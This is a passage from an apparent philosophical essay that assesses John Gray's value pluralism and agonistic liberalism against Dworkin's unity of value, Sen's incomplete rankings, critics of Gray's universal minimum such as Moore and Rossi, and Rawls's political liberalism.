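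Gray suggests that some regimes may be outperforming liberal societies on every criterion that is "not internal to the liberal form of life itself". If he counts self-government and freedom of conscience as internal to liberal life, the comparison leaves out the goods that liberals think everyone has reason to want, and he seems to avoid their objection instead of answering it. His own realism about values makes this hard to defend. If liberty is a genuine value for everyone, as Berlin thought, a society without it suffers a real loss, even if nobody there complains. Gray would do better to admit the loss and argue that it does not settle the comparison.

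### Dworkin's challenge

Gray says there are "no right answers" in hard cases about the restraint of liberty. Ronald Dworkin (1931–2013), an American legal philosopher whom Gray lists with Rawls among his opponents, spent much of his career attacking claims of this kind, beginning with those about the law. His critics held that in some hard cases the law favours neither side, so judges must use their discretion. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin replied to several arguments for this view, including the arguments that the law is vague and that lawyers disagree about it.

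Dworkin (2015) later made the same case about morality. In *Justice for Hedgehogs to Debate*, a lecture he gave in Buenos Aires in 2011, he distinguished uncertainty from indeterminacy. Someone who is uncertain does not know what the right answer is, or even whether there is one, while someone who considers a question indeterminate believes it has no right answer.

Suppose a member of a constitutional convention has read everything she can find about regimes A and B. She sees good arguments on both sides and cannot tell which are stronger. She can say that she is uncertain without further argument. But if she says that neither regime is better, she is claiming that no argument shows either to be better, including arguments she has not thought of. She needs a reason to believe this, just as she would to believe that A is better. Dworkin concludes that uncertainty, rather than indeterminacy,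 is the default when we have no more arguments.

The difference also affects what people should do. Dworkin observes that the Catholic Church has told people who are unsure whether a fetus is a person to oppose abortion anyway, because it would be terrible to be wrong. This advice could not persuade someone convinced that the question has no right answer, since he does not think he could be wrong in that way. Similarly, if the member of the convention is uncertain, she has a reason to ask for more research and to avoid a constitution that would be hard to undo. If she is convinced that neither regime is better, she may as well vote without further research.

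Dworkin complains that philosophers often defend indeterminacy with truisms about pluralism. He imagines a young woman who could become a public-interest lawyer in Los Angeles or join a kibbutz in Israel. Both lives are valuable and she cannot live both, but it does not follow that neither would be better for her. The complaint applies to Gray when he moves directly from conflicts of value to the absence of right answers, because showing that even one hard case has no right answer requires a reason that bears on that case. It applies with more force when he says that such cases are the rule in political life, because showing that requires a very ambitious theory.

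Dworkin accepted indeterminacy in some cases. He thought that Picasso was a greater artist than Braque, but that neither Picasso nor Beethoven was greater than the other, and that they were not exactly equal. His positive reason for the judgment about Picasso and Beethoven was that artists respond to the situation and traditions in which they work, so we can make only very rough comparisons across traditions.

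A pluralist could say something similar about regimes. Perhaps A's institutions were developed in response to a history of civil war and B's in response to a history of tyranny, and each set is admirable for how it dealt with its own problem. This would be the kind of argument Dworkin asked for, but it would still allow rough comparisons, as his view about art does, so it would not support Gray's view that incommensurable options are rationally incomparable.

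### The unity of value

Dworkin also had a positive reason for expecting right answers. *Justice for Hedgehogs* (Dworkin, 2011) defends the unity of value, the view that genuine values never conflict and support one another. The title refers to an essay in which Berlin divided thinkers into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Because Dworkin does not think that all values are forms of one supreme value such as happiness, *Justice for Hedgehogs, Conceptual Authenticity for Foxes* (Winter, 2015) classifies him as an unusual kind of pluralist, who accepts many values but denies that they clash.

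In one of Dworkin's examples, a colleague asks for your opinion of his draft book, which is bad. You seem to have to choose between being honest and being kind. Dworkin thinks we should ask what kindness and honesty really require. Perhaps it is not unkind to tell a person something he needs to know before he publishes. Winter sets out the general procedure, which begins with the hypothesis that values do not conflict. When two of them seem to, we look for a new understanding of at least one that would remove the conflict, and we adopt it if it fits what we already cared about in that value.

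Dworkin compares this to solving simultaneous equations, as in his theory of economic justice. He holds that a government must treat everyone's fate as equally important and must also respect each person's responsibility for his own life. If it left everything to the market, it would fail people who are disabled or who lack the talents employers want. If it redistributed all the money equally every year, it would make people's decisions about work and saving pointless. Dworkin therefore asks what insurance average people would buy against such misfortunes if they had equal wealth and faced equal risks. The government should collect the premiums as taxes and pay out what the policies would have paid. He thinks this fully satisfies both demands.

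If this method worked in general, it could settle the choice between A and B. Suppose that some of A's security comes from locking up suspects without a proper trial. Dworkin might say that security, properly understood, is protection from wrongful violence by anyone, including the state. A's score for security might then fall from 8 to 5, level with B's. B would then be better than A even by the crude rule, since it has fairer procedures and is no worse in any other way.

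Dworkin expects such reinterpretations to succeed because he thinks no moral judgement is "barely" true. Each needs a moral case that draws on other moral judgements, so moral truths have to fit together. Hurka (2011), in *Ronald Dworkin, Justice for Hedgehogs*, doubts this. A particular experience can be good only because of some feature it has, such as being pleasant, but "pleasure is good" may simply be true, without anything that makes it so. Hurka also questions how much the method adds. Dworkin concludes that the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them, but we could reach this familiar result by weighing two independent principles against each other.

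Winter thinks the method often removes a conflict by leaving out part of what we cared about, which he calls value erosion. As an absurd example, we could define security as safety from all violence except terrorist attacks that a government could prevent only by violating civil liberties. Security and liberty would then be in harmony, but the attacks would still kill people. He makes the same objection to Dworkin's account of liberty as the freedom to do as you like so long as you respect the moral rights of others. If an egalitarian state jails a basketball player for charging the public to watch him, Dworkin has to say that it does not infringe the player's liberty, which Winter finds hard to take seriously. This is a strong objection, and it also applies to the reinterpretation of A's security. An innocent man detained in A has lost something, but the detentions may also have kept his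 neighbour alive.

Winter's main counter-example is less convincing. He imagines an epidemic that only a few people have the talent to treat, all of whom have severe seasonal depression and won't work in winter for any salary. The state must either leave those who fall ill in winter untreated, which he says violates equality, or force the doctors to work, which violates liberty. But a government that has done everything it decently can for its winter patients may be treating them with equal concern even though it has failed to cure them. Winter replies that equality would then depend on people's liberties, while Dworkin has already made liberty depend on people's rights to equality. This mutual dependence is less of a problem than it sounds, because the unknowns in simultaneous equations also depend on each other, which is acceptable as long as the equations have a solution.

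Simultaneous equations can also have many solutions, as x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 20 do. Dworkin admits something like this about values when he says that different people may construct perfectly integrated interpretations "which end differently". He thinks each person should then stand by what he believes. So the demand for coherence may under-determine our values. One set of values may still be the true one, but we could not identify it by coherence alone.

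### What can a pluralist reply?

The unity of value is a bold thesis that is easy to doubt. The philosopher Carl Knight argues that it is false if values can conflict even in a fairly weak sense, where one value gives us some reason to act in one way, another gives us some reason to act differently, and we cannot do both. He thinks that equality and total welfare obviously conflict like this. But one of the reasons may still be stronger, so such a conflict can have a right answer. *Grasping at the Grail*, the Harvard Political Review's review of Dworkin's book, similarly argues that we may feel pulled in two directions at first even though one decision is morally superior. So even if values do conflict, Gray still has to answer the demand for a positive argument.

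Sen offers the beginning of an answer. He thinks that reasoning can itself lead us to conclude that two options are unranked. He imagines a man, Ashraf, who can stop terrorists either from destroying the empty ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After reasoning as far as anyone could, Ashraf may conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other options. For instance, he would let Nineveh be destroyed to save the whole of Syria.

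Sen also asks why, if A is not better than B, B must be at least as good as A. Anyone who insists on this is also making a positive claim, which needs an argument as much as Gray's does. Dworkin would have to agree, since he says that none of "A is better", "B is better" and "neither is better" is the default. His challenge requires Gray to argue for his claim, but it does not put the burden of proof on pluralists alone.

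Dworkin's rejection of bare moral truths gives the pluralist a further argument. If someone claims that B is better than A because fair procedure counts for slightly more than security, then on Dworkin's view there must be a moral case for that claim. A utilitarian can supply one by working out how much each contributes to happiness. If security and fair procedure are both ultimate values, it is harder to see what could make one exact weighting correct and a slightly different one mistaken. This is a positive reason to expect unranked options, though it does not prove that there is no correct weighting, and it does not depend on anyone's having failed to find an answer.

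In Buenos Aires, Dworkin said the best interpretation of a mature legal system was extremely unlikely to be "some kind of a tie", because there are so many statutes and precedents to interpret. He may be right about ties, since the more we know about two options, the more likely it is that some small difference will make one better. But A and B are not tied, and they remained unranked when A's police improved. A larger body of law can also make options harder to rank by bringing in more values.

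None of this shows that a particular pair of regimes is unranked. The member of the constitutional convention may still wonder whether she has missed an argument. Sen distinguishes assertive incompleteness, where someone concludes that two options have no ranking, from tentative incompleteness, where she has not found one yet. He thinks that in either case it is reasonable to choose an option that is not known to be worse than another. His example is Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not tell which of two haystacks was better, when it could reasonably have eaten either. Gray would have to give up the claim that there are no right answers to find, but he could still defend much of his politics on this basis.

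Dworkin noticed that the need to act can change a question. Suppose Congress orders a statue of either Picasso or Beethoven, whichever was the greater artist. The officials cannot just report that neither was. They have to ask which statue would now be better to build, and considerations such as public taste become relevant. The same is true of regimes. A country that has had an elected parliament for two centuries could become like A only by closing the parliament and suppressing the people who objected. B is clearly better for that country, even if A and B are unranked in general. An outsider who prefers order should be able to see this, so the judgement is not relative to the standards of whoever makes it. The judgement also fits Gray's view that societies settle conflicts of value according to their own traditions. But when a tradition settles a conflict in this way, people have a reason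 for their choice, so there may be fewer radical choices in politics than Gray suggests.

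## Can a pluralist condemn any regime without contradiction?

Gray leaves the choice between many regimes open, but he has never thought that every regime is acceptable. *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) calls some regimes "thoroughly illegitimate". He bases this judgment on the universal minimum, the goods, virtues and norms that any decent society must respect whatever its culture. Several critics think a pluralist cannot consistently appeal to such a minimum. If no single standard settles all conflicts of value, it is not obvious how the minimum can settle the conflict between a slave-owning society and the people who condemn it. How serious this problem is depends partly on what the minimum contains, and Gray made it considerably more demanding between 1995 and 2000.

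### How the list grew

In the 1995 essay, Gray declines to say exactly what the minimum is or how we know it. He gives only examples: freedom from the threat of violent death, the virtue of sympathy, and norms of fairness. For more, he points to Hart and another Oxford philosopher, Stuart Hampshire.

Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), reasoned from a few obvious facts. People can easily hurt one another, nobody is strong enough to be safe alone, and everyone has limited goodwill, resources and self-control. If such people want to survive together, they need rules against violence and some rules about property and promises. Hart called this the minimum content of natural law. He acknowledged that a society can last while protecting only some of its members, as slave-owning societies did, so a minimum taken from Hart alone would not condemn slavery.

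Hampshire's *Innocence and Experience* (1989) adds a procedural requirement. Hampshire thought that ideas of the good life would always conflict, but that every society has to settle disputes, and that settling them fairly means hearing both sides. He also counted enslavement among the great evils, but the procedural rule would not exclude it, since a court might listen to a runaway slave and then send him back to his owner.

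Gray closed this gap in *Where Pluralists and Liberals Part Company* (1998) by treating slavery and genocide as bars to a worthwhile life. This adds to the minimum and also changes its basis from what a society needs to survive, which was Hart's question, to what a person needs to live well.

The list in *Two Faces of Liberalism* is much longer. Bacon reports that Gray condemns institutionalised torture, religious persecution, the suppression of minorities, the humiliation of citizens, the destruction of the environment and the failure to meet basic needs. Gray also says that no life goes well without courage and prudence, and that justice depends on sympathy for other people. He expects a legitimate regime today to have the rule of law, representative institutions and a government its citizens can remove.

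| Version of the minimum | Main requirement | A regime it newly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Hart (1961) | Rules against violence, for at least some members | One that protects nobody from attack |
| Hampshire (1989), procedural part | A fair hearing for both sides | One that relies on secret trials |
| Gray (1998) | No slavery or genocide | A stable slave state with careful courts |
| Gray (2000) | Basic needs, no persecution, removable government | An orderly one-party state |

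### Moore's dilemma

The political theorist Matthew Moore (2009), in *Pluralism, Relativism, and Liberalism*, asks what gives the minimum its authority. Presumably it rests on some duty, such as letting people have lives worth living. Moore argues that this duty is either one value among many or supreme. If it is one among many, a society may rank it low, and Gray has no ground for complaint. If it is supreme, it settles conflicts with all other values, and pluralism is false.

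Ancient Athens is a good test of whether a pluralist can condemn a regime. Slaves mined the silver that paid for its fleet, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books recalls Benjamin Constant's view that Athenian democracy depended on slavery. An Athenian might grant that a slave's freedom is worth something but hold that the city's greatness is worth more. Gray wants to call this ranking mistaken, and Moore asks how he can do so consistently with his pluralism.

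Part of the dispute is only about what "relativism" means. Moore uses it to mean the inability to rank value systems. Gray rejects the label in its usual sense, that moral truth varies with the standards of whoever is judging. He says that many value systems cannot be ranked, so he is a relativist about those in Moore's sense and need not object to being called one. This difference in meaning explains most of the disagreement about regimes that meet the minimum. It does not resolve the case of Athens, where Gray needs to say that one ranking is wrong and Moore doubts that he can.

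Gray's best reply is that values are sometimes incommensurable, which does not imply that any given pair is. Times Higher Education's *Hayek swapped for Swampy* makes the same point about the least implausible forms of pluralism, which claim only that some values may not be demonstrably better than others. A pluralist can hold that freeing the slaves matters more than the glory of Athens, while thinking it is unranked against saving the city from a famine. Like the ranking of the four regimes, this one is incomplete but consistent. The duty can therefore be one value among many and still outrank some of the others.

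The minimum seems to require more than this, however. Gray presumably thinks that no quantity of ships and tragedies could make up for slavery, so the minimum takes priority over everything outside it. This priority resembles monism, the other half of Moore's dilemma, but monism requires one correct ranking of all values. The minimum has several parts, which can conflict with no right ranking between them, and regimes that meet it may be unranked too. In *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?* (2017), Enzo Rossi denies that Gray's basic rights implicitly commit him to monism, because even the most fundamental interests can conflict, so no system of rights protects them all equally.

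Moore's dilemma therefore doesn't prove that Gray contradicts himself, but the reply to it commits him to a rule of priority that holds in every society. He can no longer object to Rawls's priority for the basic liberties simply because it is a rule of priority. He has to argue that protection from slavery deserves priority in every society and that freedom of speech does not.

Gray also says in *Two Faces of Liberalism* that what one way of life praises another condemns, and that value-pluralism is "the claim that both may be right". Rossi takes him to accept true contradictions about value, and concludes that no normative theory could be consistent with this view. If that is Gray's position, his condemnation of slavery has very little force, because the slave-owner's praise of it might also be true. The problem is worse in classical logic, where a contradiction implies every statement.

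Gray does not need anything so drastic. He grants in the same passage that the good itself may contain no contradictions, though it appears in incompatible ways of life. A soldier's code may rightly praise a quick temper that a monastery rightly condemns, because it helps a soldier and harms a monk. But slavery ruins the slave's life under any code. Gray also says pluralism lets us reject some judgements about the good as errors, and he can include the Athenian's among them.

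### What justifies the floor?

Gray needs a reason beyond consistency to prefer his own partial ranking, because the Athenian could also have a consistent one, with the glory of the city at the top.

Gray's reason is that certain experiences are bad for anybody. As Bacon quotes him, the claim that there are universal evils rests on experiences that are "much the same for all human beings", not on a "consensus of belief". This is a better foundation than agreement, because it holds even though many societies have approved of slavery. An enslaved person suffers in much the same way whether or not his neighbours, or even his own religion, approve of slavery.

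Shared experience shows that torture is bad for the person tortured, but not that a government must not torture him. Torturers use torture because they know it hurts. To condemn the government, Gray needs the further premise that a regime owes something to each person it rules.

Gray could defend this premise fairly modestly. He judges regimes by how well people can live under them, and a regime that makes a decent life impossible for some of its subjects has given them no reason to accept it. Rossi points to a similar thought from the political theorist John Horton, who says that a political settlement must be in some sense acceptable to the parties, not ruthlessly imposed by one side on another. The Athenian may answer that slaves are not parties to anything. At that point Gray can only say, as most moral theorists would, that the Athenian is wrong. A moral realist is entitled to say this,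 but he cannot expect it to persuade the Athenian.

Bacon himself objects that pluralism undermines the moral minimum. If liberty has rival interpretations that reason cannot choose between, so do humiliation, sympathy and persecution. One person may see sympathy where another sees cowardice. Bacon also cites the literary theorist Stanley Fish, who argues that a universal standard such as "don't be cruel" is either too general to decide anything or specific enough to be controversial. Fish also remarks that the views everyone supposedly rejects always turn out to have supporters, and that the believer in common ground must then eliminate these supporters or declare them insane.

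The last point doesn't apply to Gray, who has said that the minimum does not depend on consensus. The point about interpretation is partly right. People disagree about whether an airport search is humiliating, and the minimum doesn't settle that question. But a standard with disputed cases can still have clear ones. Red Guards humiliated teachers when they paraded them in dunce's caps during China's Cultural Revolution, and we can know that without settling the question about airport searches.

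Still, the objection becomes stronger as the list grows. "No slavery" leaves some room for argument about prison labour and debt bondage, but "no humiliation" and "no suppression of minorities" leave much more. Gray complained that Rawls's principles leave the structure of basic liberties under-determined, but much of what Gray added to his own list in 2000 is under-determined too.

### When no regime can meet it all

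Gray accepts that some countries, whatever they do, cannot fully meet even the minimum requirements of a worthwhile life. Removing a tyrant may start a civil war, and a state strong enough to prevent anarchy may abuse its power.

In 1999, for example, the government of Sierra Leone made peace with rebels who had killed and mutilated thousands of civilians. It pardoned their leader, Foday Sankoh, and gave his fighters an amnesty. Refusing would have kept open the possibility of justice for the victims, but would probably also have prolonged the war. Either way, people would go without something the minimum promises them. (In the event, fighting resumed the following year, and the war ended only in 2002.)

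If the minimum only separates acceptable conduct from unacceptable, both courses fail and it can't help the government choose between them. If it also measures how badly a course fails, it can still rule out some choices, such as an amnesty with no prospect of peace, which would have been worse than either. Where the remaining choices are unranked, Gray says in *Two Faces of Liberalism* that there may be several right solutions. This softens his 1995 statement that hard cases about liberty have no right answers, and it seems an improvement because it lets him say that a government acted well without saying that the alternative was a mistake.

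It makes sense to condemn a regime as illegitimate for falling below the floor only if it could have done better. A government that cannot feed its people after a failed harvest is in a different position from Stalin's, which kept exporting grain in 1932 and 1933 while millions starved. Rulers will abuse the excuse that they had no alternative, and those who torture usually plead necessity. But whether torture was the only way to prevent a massacre is largely a question of fact, and the ruler's word does not settle it.

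The same distinction applies to judgements of the past. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books asks whether we would rather that democratic Athens had never existed, if it really depended on slavery. Gray can condemn Athenian slavery without answering, because what the Athenians owed their slaves is a separate question from whether the world is better for having had Athens in it.

### Does the longer list bring liberalism back?

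Robert Talisse (2000), in *Two-Faced Liberalism*, argues that Gray cannot answer Rawls's doubts about the stability of a mere bargain without reinstating the principles of the Enlightenment liberalism he attacks. William Curtis (2007), in *Liberals and Pluralists*, calls Gray's theory morally minimal but thinks it implies an ideal of citizenship that it never fully states, in which citizens must be able to engage in dialogue with people unlike themselves. Curtis argues that only a liberal education can give them the necessary traits, and that this requirement limits how much diversity a liberal society can accommodate.

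Gray's 2000 list of minimum requirements may reintroduce liberalism. In 1995 he had allowed that a regime whose institutions "lack public accountability" might meet the minimum better than a weak liberal state. The 2000 list includes representative institutions and removable governments, which such a regime does not have. This change also undercuts his earlier claim that most regimes that met the minimum were not liberal. Very few governments before the nineteenth century could be voted out, so hardly any earlier regime would meet the longer list. Yet in the same book, in a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, Gray praises the Ottoman Empire as "a regime of toleration", while admitting that it gave non-Muslims an inferior status.

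The best answer is that the list, though long, requires much less than liberalism does. Gray says that regimes "liberal and otherwise" can respect human rights, which he regards as minimum standards for peaceful coexistence, not an ideal constitution. Nothing on the list requires a state to be neutral between religions, promote personal autonomy or give free speech priority over public order. Malaysia shows that voters can remove a government even in a state that is not liberal. Its official religion is Islam and its law restricts preaching other faiths to Muslims, yet in 2018 voters dismissed a coalition that had governed since independence in 1957. It is debatable whether Malaysia protects its minorities well enough to meet the list's standards, but it would not fail for being illiberal.

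Rossi defends Gray along similar lines. He describes the minimum as a threshold that marks off interests all human beings happen to share, and thinks that even very illiberal regimes can reach it. This is convincing for the minimum he has in mind, peace and a few basic rights, but less convincing for a requirement that governments be removable. Everyone has an interest in not starving, but many people have lived good lives under rulers they could not dismiss.

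Gray could deal with this by separating the evils on his list from the institutions. He might say that removable governments are not part of a worthwhile life but are usually necessary to protect it. There is some good evidence for this. Sen has long argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has suffered a major famine, whereas tens of millions of people died in China's famine of 1959–61, when officials were afraid to report the truth. On this view, a state without elections is suspect but not condemned in advance, because it might show over a long period that it can protect its people in some other way.

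## How does agonistic liberalism differ from Rawls's liberalism?

Gray's 1995 essay stressed his distance from Rawls, but his longer list of 2000 brings him fairly close to the constitutional democracy Rawls defends. Gray thought Rawls's later theory, political liberalism, would leave politics with almost nothing to decide. He was responding to the first edition of *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls kept revising the theory, and he thought his best statement of it was a 1997 essay, which appears in the expanded edition (Rawls, 2005). Several of Gray's charges are weaker against that essay than against the 1993 book.

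### Rawls's political liberalism

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls assumed that the citizens of a just society would come to share his theory as part of a general moral outlook. He later decided that this was unrealistic, because people who are free to think and worship as they like end up with different religions and philosophies, and a state could keep them all in one only by force. He then asked how a just society can last when its citizens are "profoundly divided by reasonable though incompatible" doctrines (quoted in *Rawls on political liberalism*, 2011).

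Rawls calls a doctrine comprehensive if it covers most of life. Catholicism is one example, and Mill's belief that people should examine and choose their own way of living is another. People can disagree about such doctrines without being selfish or prejudiced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes this deep disagreement as a normal result of human reasoning under fairly good conditions. Rawls attributes it to the "burdens of judgment", the difficulties that stop careful people from reaching the same conclusion.

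For example, two people can reason well about assisted dying and still disagree. The evidence about whether it puts pressure on old people is mixed, and they may weigh it differently even if they agree about which parts are relevant. They may also interpret "dignity" differently, because the word is vague. One may have nursed a parent through a painful death, while the other has worked with disabled patients who feared becoming a burden. There are also serious moral considerations on both sides.

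Citing Berlin, Rawls also says that there is no social world without loss. He notes that any set of institutions has room for only some values, so people have to choose among things they cherish, and many of these decisions may seem to have no clear answer. A worthwhile way of life may die out even in a just society. Rawls regrets this but does not think it makes the society unjust.

Rawls's solution is a theory of justice for political institutions only, which he calls a political conception. He builds it from ideas he finds in the public culture of a democracy, chiefly that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. People with different comprehensive doctrines can then support the same political conception, each for their own reasons. He calls this an overlapping consensus.

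For example, Rawls describes how the legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im reinterprets Islamic law. An-Na'im treats Muhammad's earlier teachings, from Mecca, as the permanent message of Islam, and the later ones, from Medina, as suited to the seventh century. On this reading, Islamic law supports constitutional democracy and the equality of men and women. A Catholic can reach similar conclusions from the Second Vatican Council's declaration on religious freedom, which rests on the dignity of the person. Neither has to accept the other's theology. Rawls wants this kind of support because he thinks an agreement based on interests alone would depend on luck. He calls such an agreement "a mere modus vivendi" in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987).

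Political liberalism also includes an ideal of public reason. When officials and candidates argue about fundamental questions, they should give reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. These questions concern either constitutional essentials, such as who may vote and what freedom of religion covers, or basic economic and social justice. Voters should ideally judge them as if they were legislators. The duty is moral, not legal, because a law enforcing it would violate freedom of speech, and it does not apply to discussions in churches, universities or newspapers. Citizens may also bring religion into political debate if they give properly public reasons in due course. For example, someone may quote the parable of the Good Samaritan to support a welfare law, but should at some point defend the law without it.

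Public reason gives the state a kind of neutrality between ideas of the good life. Young (2002), in *Illusions of Difference?*, notes that Rawls was wary of the word "neutrality" because it is easy to misunderstand. A government should not set out to favour one comprehensive doctrine over another, but its laws will still affect which of them flourish. If schools teach children that they have a right to leave their religion, a strict sect will probably lose members, even though nobody designed the lesson to weaken it.

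### What Gray and Rawls agree about

Neither Gray nor Rawls wants the state to enforce one comprehensive doctrine. Both would reject a government that made Mill's ideal of individuality official, as Gray acknowledges, but for different reasons. Rawls thinks many citizens, particularly religious ones, could reasonably reject the ideal, and that imposing it would fail to respect them as equals. Gray thinks no comprehensive theory can settle conflicts between such ideals when the goods involved are incommensurable.

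Gray and Rawls also agree more about the purpose of politics than Gray suggests. Gray follows Hobbes in thinking that politics should pursue peace, not truth. Rawls says that "the zeal to embody the whole truth in politics" is incompatible with public reason.

Gray does not count Rawls as an agonistic liberal, though people often say online that he does, perhaps because of similarities like these. The 1995 essay places "the later Rawls" among the traditional liberals, in a line from Locke through Kant and Mill, and presents agonistic liberalism as an alternative to all of them. Rawls might qualify if the label covered every liberal who denies having a complete vision of politics and society, but Gray defines it by the limits of rational choice between values.

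| Question | Gray (1995) | Rawls as Gray describes him | Rawls by 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do political principles come from? | Settlements within particular traditions | An existing moral consensus | Ideas in a democracy's public culture |
| How much do they decide? | They leave most hard cases open | All the main questions of liberty and distribution | They rule out some answers and leave several reasonable ones |
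| Can they change? | Yes, with each new settlement | No | Interpretations can, but equal basic liberties must remain |
| Who should settle disputes? | Mainly legislatures | Courts | Courts, legislatures and voters, using public reason |
| What are citizens loyal to? | Particular institutions and a common culture | Principles of justice | Political ideals, which their own doctrines support |

### Are Rawls's principles too definite?

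Gray takes Rawls to be deriving his principles from an existing consensus, and doubts that any real consensus could yield principles so definite. One of Gray's examples is the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Many Americans think that people should keep what they earn, whether or not this helps anyone poorer, so Gray concludes that the principle cannot follow uncontroversially from what Americans already believe.

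This is true of Americans, but it misdescribes Rawls's method. Rawls first works out principles for free and equal citizens, and only then asks whether people with different doctrines could come to support them. He does not derive the principles from what those doctrines have in common. In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1989) answers the worry that the phrase "overlapping consensus" makes his theory "political" in the wrong way, as if he had adjusted it to prevailing opinion.

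But Gray can repeat his objection at the earlier stage. People who agree that citizens are free and equal still disagree about what fairness requires. One may infer the difference principle, and another may infer that people should have equal opportunities and then keep whatever they gain. Gerald Gaus strengthens the objection in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* by arguing that the free use of reason produces disagreement about all but a few highly abstract points of politics.

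Rawls came to accept a good deal of this. The 1997 essay describes a family of reasonable liberal conceptions, of which his own theory is only one. A conception belongs to the family if it lists certain basic rights and liberties, gives them special priority over the general good, and ensures that everyone has adequate means to use them. Rawls includes Jürgen Habermas's theory of democratic discussion, and Catholic views of the common good when their supporters express them in political terms. In a letter to his editor in 1998, he said his own theory now had only "a minor role" in the book. He had already defined a liberal conception this way in the 1993 edition, but he later put much more emphasis on the variety of such conceptions.

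Rawls still required each conception to be complete, that is, to order political values well enough to give a reasonable answer to nearly all fundamental questions. This is weaker than the determinacy Gray rejects, because an answer can be reasonable without being the only reasonable one. In the dispute over publishing tax records, one citizen might rank openness first and another privacy, and both orderings might be complete and reasonable. Rawls says that reasonable conceptions do not always lead to the same conclusion and that disagreement is the normal case. He can therefore accept that political values are sometimes incommensurable, so long as there is some reasonable way to order them.

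Gray's remaining complaint is that the family is too small, since all its members are liberal. Hampshire made a similar point when he reviewed the 1993 book for The New York Review of Books. He imagined a calm, well-informed person who believes that only a few people know the truth about good and evil, and that everyone else will be ruined unless they respect the authority of those few. Most of us would call this person mistaken but not unreasonable. Rawls calls such people unreasonable if they will not offer others terms fit for free and equal citizens. He can define the word this way, but then an agreement among "reasonable" people is partly an agreement among people he selected for being liberal.

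Rawls's family of reasonable liberal conceptions of justice is a standard for constitutional democracies, and he did not demand that every society become one. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he argued that liberal countries should accept certain non-liberal ones as equal members of international society. Such a country may have an official religion and reserve some offices for its believers, but it must respect basic human rights and consult its people. These requirements resemble Gray's universal minimum. Rawls nevertheless thought that liberal societies were more just than these "decent" ones, whereas Gray denies that liberal societies are generally better. By the end of the 1990s, they disagreed more about this than about how many liberal constitutions are acceptable.

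### Should the principles be fixed?

Gray asks why Rawls bases fixed principles on the consensus of one moment when that consensus changes over time. American opinion about the rights of women and black citizens changed greatly between 1890 and 1993, and presumably would keep changing.

Rawls agrees that political conceptions should change. He says that people may propose new ones and older ones may lose supporters, which he thinks is important because new groups might otherwise have no way to state their claims. For example, he had written little about the family before the 1990s, and said this was his own fault, not political liberalism's. In the 1997 essay, he argues that wives must have all the same basic rights as their husbands. He also mentions a proposal to give a wife who raises the children an equal share of what her husband earns during the marriage.

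But Rawls does want some things to stay fixed. In 1993 he said that a liberal conception should settle the content of certain basic liberties once and for all and take them off the political agenda. He doubted that Americans could validly repeal the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion, even by following the correct amendment procedure. In 1997 he still said that citizens must "give up forever" the hope of establishing their own religion's dominance.

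Rawls wants to put basic liberties beyond political negotiation so that people can be secure in them, a reason that has little to do with the authority of the consensus at a particular time. If a religious minority might lose its freedom at the next election, its members cannot plan their lives with much confidence, and they may feel that they must win power before their rivals do. A protection that the majority can renegotiate is worth less to them, even if the majority never renegotiates it. This argument seems right about religious persecution, and Gray himself does not treat slavery or persecution as open to negotiation in his later work. Gray's objection is stronger against the details of Rawls's scheme, such as the limits of political speech, than against the decision to fix anything at all.

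### Do courts replace politics?

Gray calls Rawls's position legalism. He says that it removes the principles of liberty and distribution from political life, so that nothing important is left for politics to decide. Gray exaggerates, particularly about distribution. Rawls thought that a constitution should guarantee a social minimum but should not contain the difference principle, partly because it is hard to tell whether a society satisfies that principle. He also said that many or most political questions are not fundamental, such as those about taxes, property law, pollution, national parks and museums. In his view, legislators may decide these without relying on public reasons alone.

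Rawls's political liberalism does not require judges to have the last word. He called a supreme court the exemplar of public reason, but he thought that whether it should be able to strike down laws depends on a country's history and political culture. His 1997 essay applies public reason to legislators and voters as well as judges. If they follow it, a law that wins a majority is legitimate, although some citizens may think it mistaken.

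Gray is more accurate about the kind of reasoning Rawls expects. Rawls compares the citizen's duty to that of a judge, who cannot resolve an evenly balanced case simply by appealing to her own political views. He also thinks citizens should not bargain from strength on fundamental questions. Suppose a small religious party offers to vote for farm subsidies if the larger parties let its members worship in public. Everyone may gain from the deal, but Rawls would object that the minority had to trade votes for something its members were owed. Gray quotes Hampshire's view that the most plausible way to keep public order is political compromise through established institutions. Rawls wants those institutions too, but he limits what people may bargain over.

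Slavery is a difficult test for both Gray's liberalism and Rawls's. In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) asks how political liberals could have opposed Stephen Douglas in his 1858 debates with Abraham Lincoln without relying on a comprehensive moral view. Douglas wanted the federal government to let the settlers of each new territory vote on slavery. Rawls answers that slavery violates reciprocity, since nobody could expect a slave, as a free and equal citizen, to accept it. But American public culture in 1858 did not treat slaves as citizens, so an abolitionist needed a deeper moral claim than that culture supplied.

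The example is awkward for Gray too, because Douglas was proposing to use local politics to settle an issue that divided the country. Congress had tried this in Kansas in 1854, and armed supporters of each side went there to fight. The Supreme Court then tried to settle the issue in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) by ruling that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories, which made the conflict worse. This history supports Gray's suspicion that judges cannot end a deep moral conflict by declaring one side right, but it gives no reason to think that legislators can end one either.

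### Abortion

Gray's main example of the dangers of legalism is abortion in the United States. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) had made it a constitutional right until a fetus could survive outside the womb. Gray argued that a dispute about constitutional rights ends in complete victory for one side. He contrasted the United States with New Zealand, Britain, France, Portugal and Italy, where legislatures had reached settlements that people could live with.

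Gray also associated Rawls with the American approach. In a footnote in his 1993 book, which Hampshire quotes in The New York Review of Books, Rawls considered respect for human life, the reproduction of political society and the equality of women, and believed that any reasonable balance of these values would give women a qualified right to abortion in the first three months. His argument rests on these values, not on the Fourteenth Amendment as Gray claims. Still, the footnote can fairly be charged with false determinacy, because it treats one answer to a bitter dispute as the only reasonable one.

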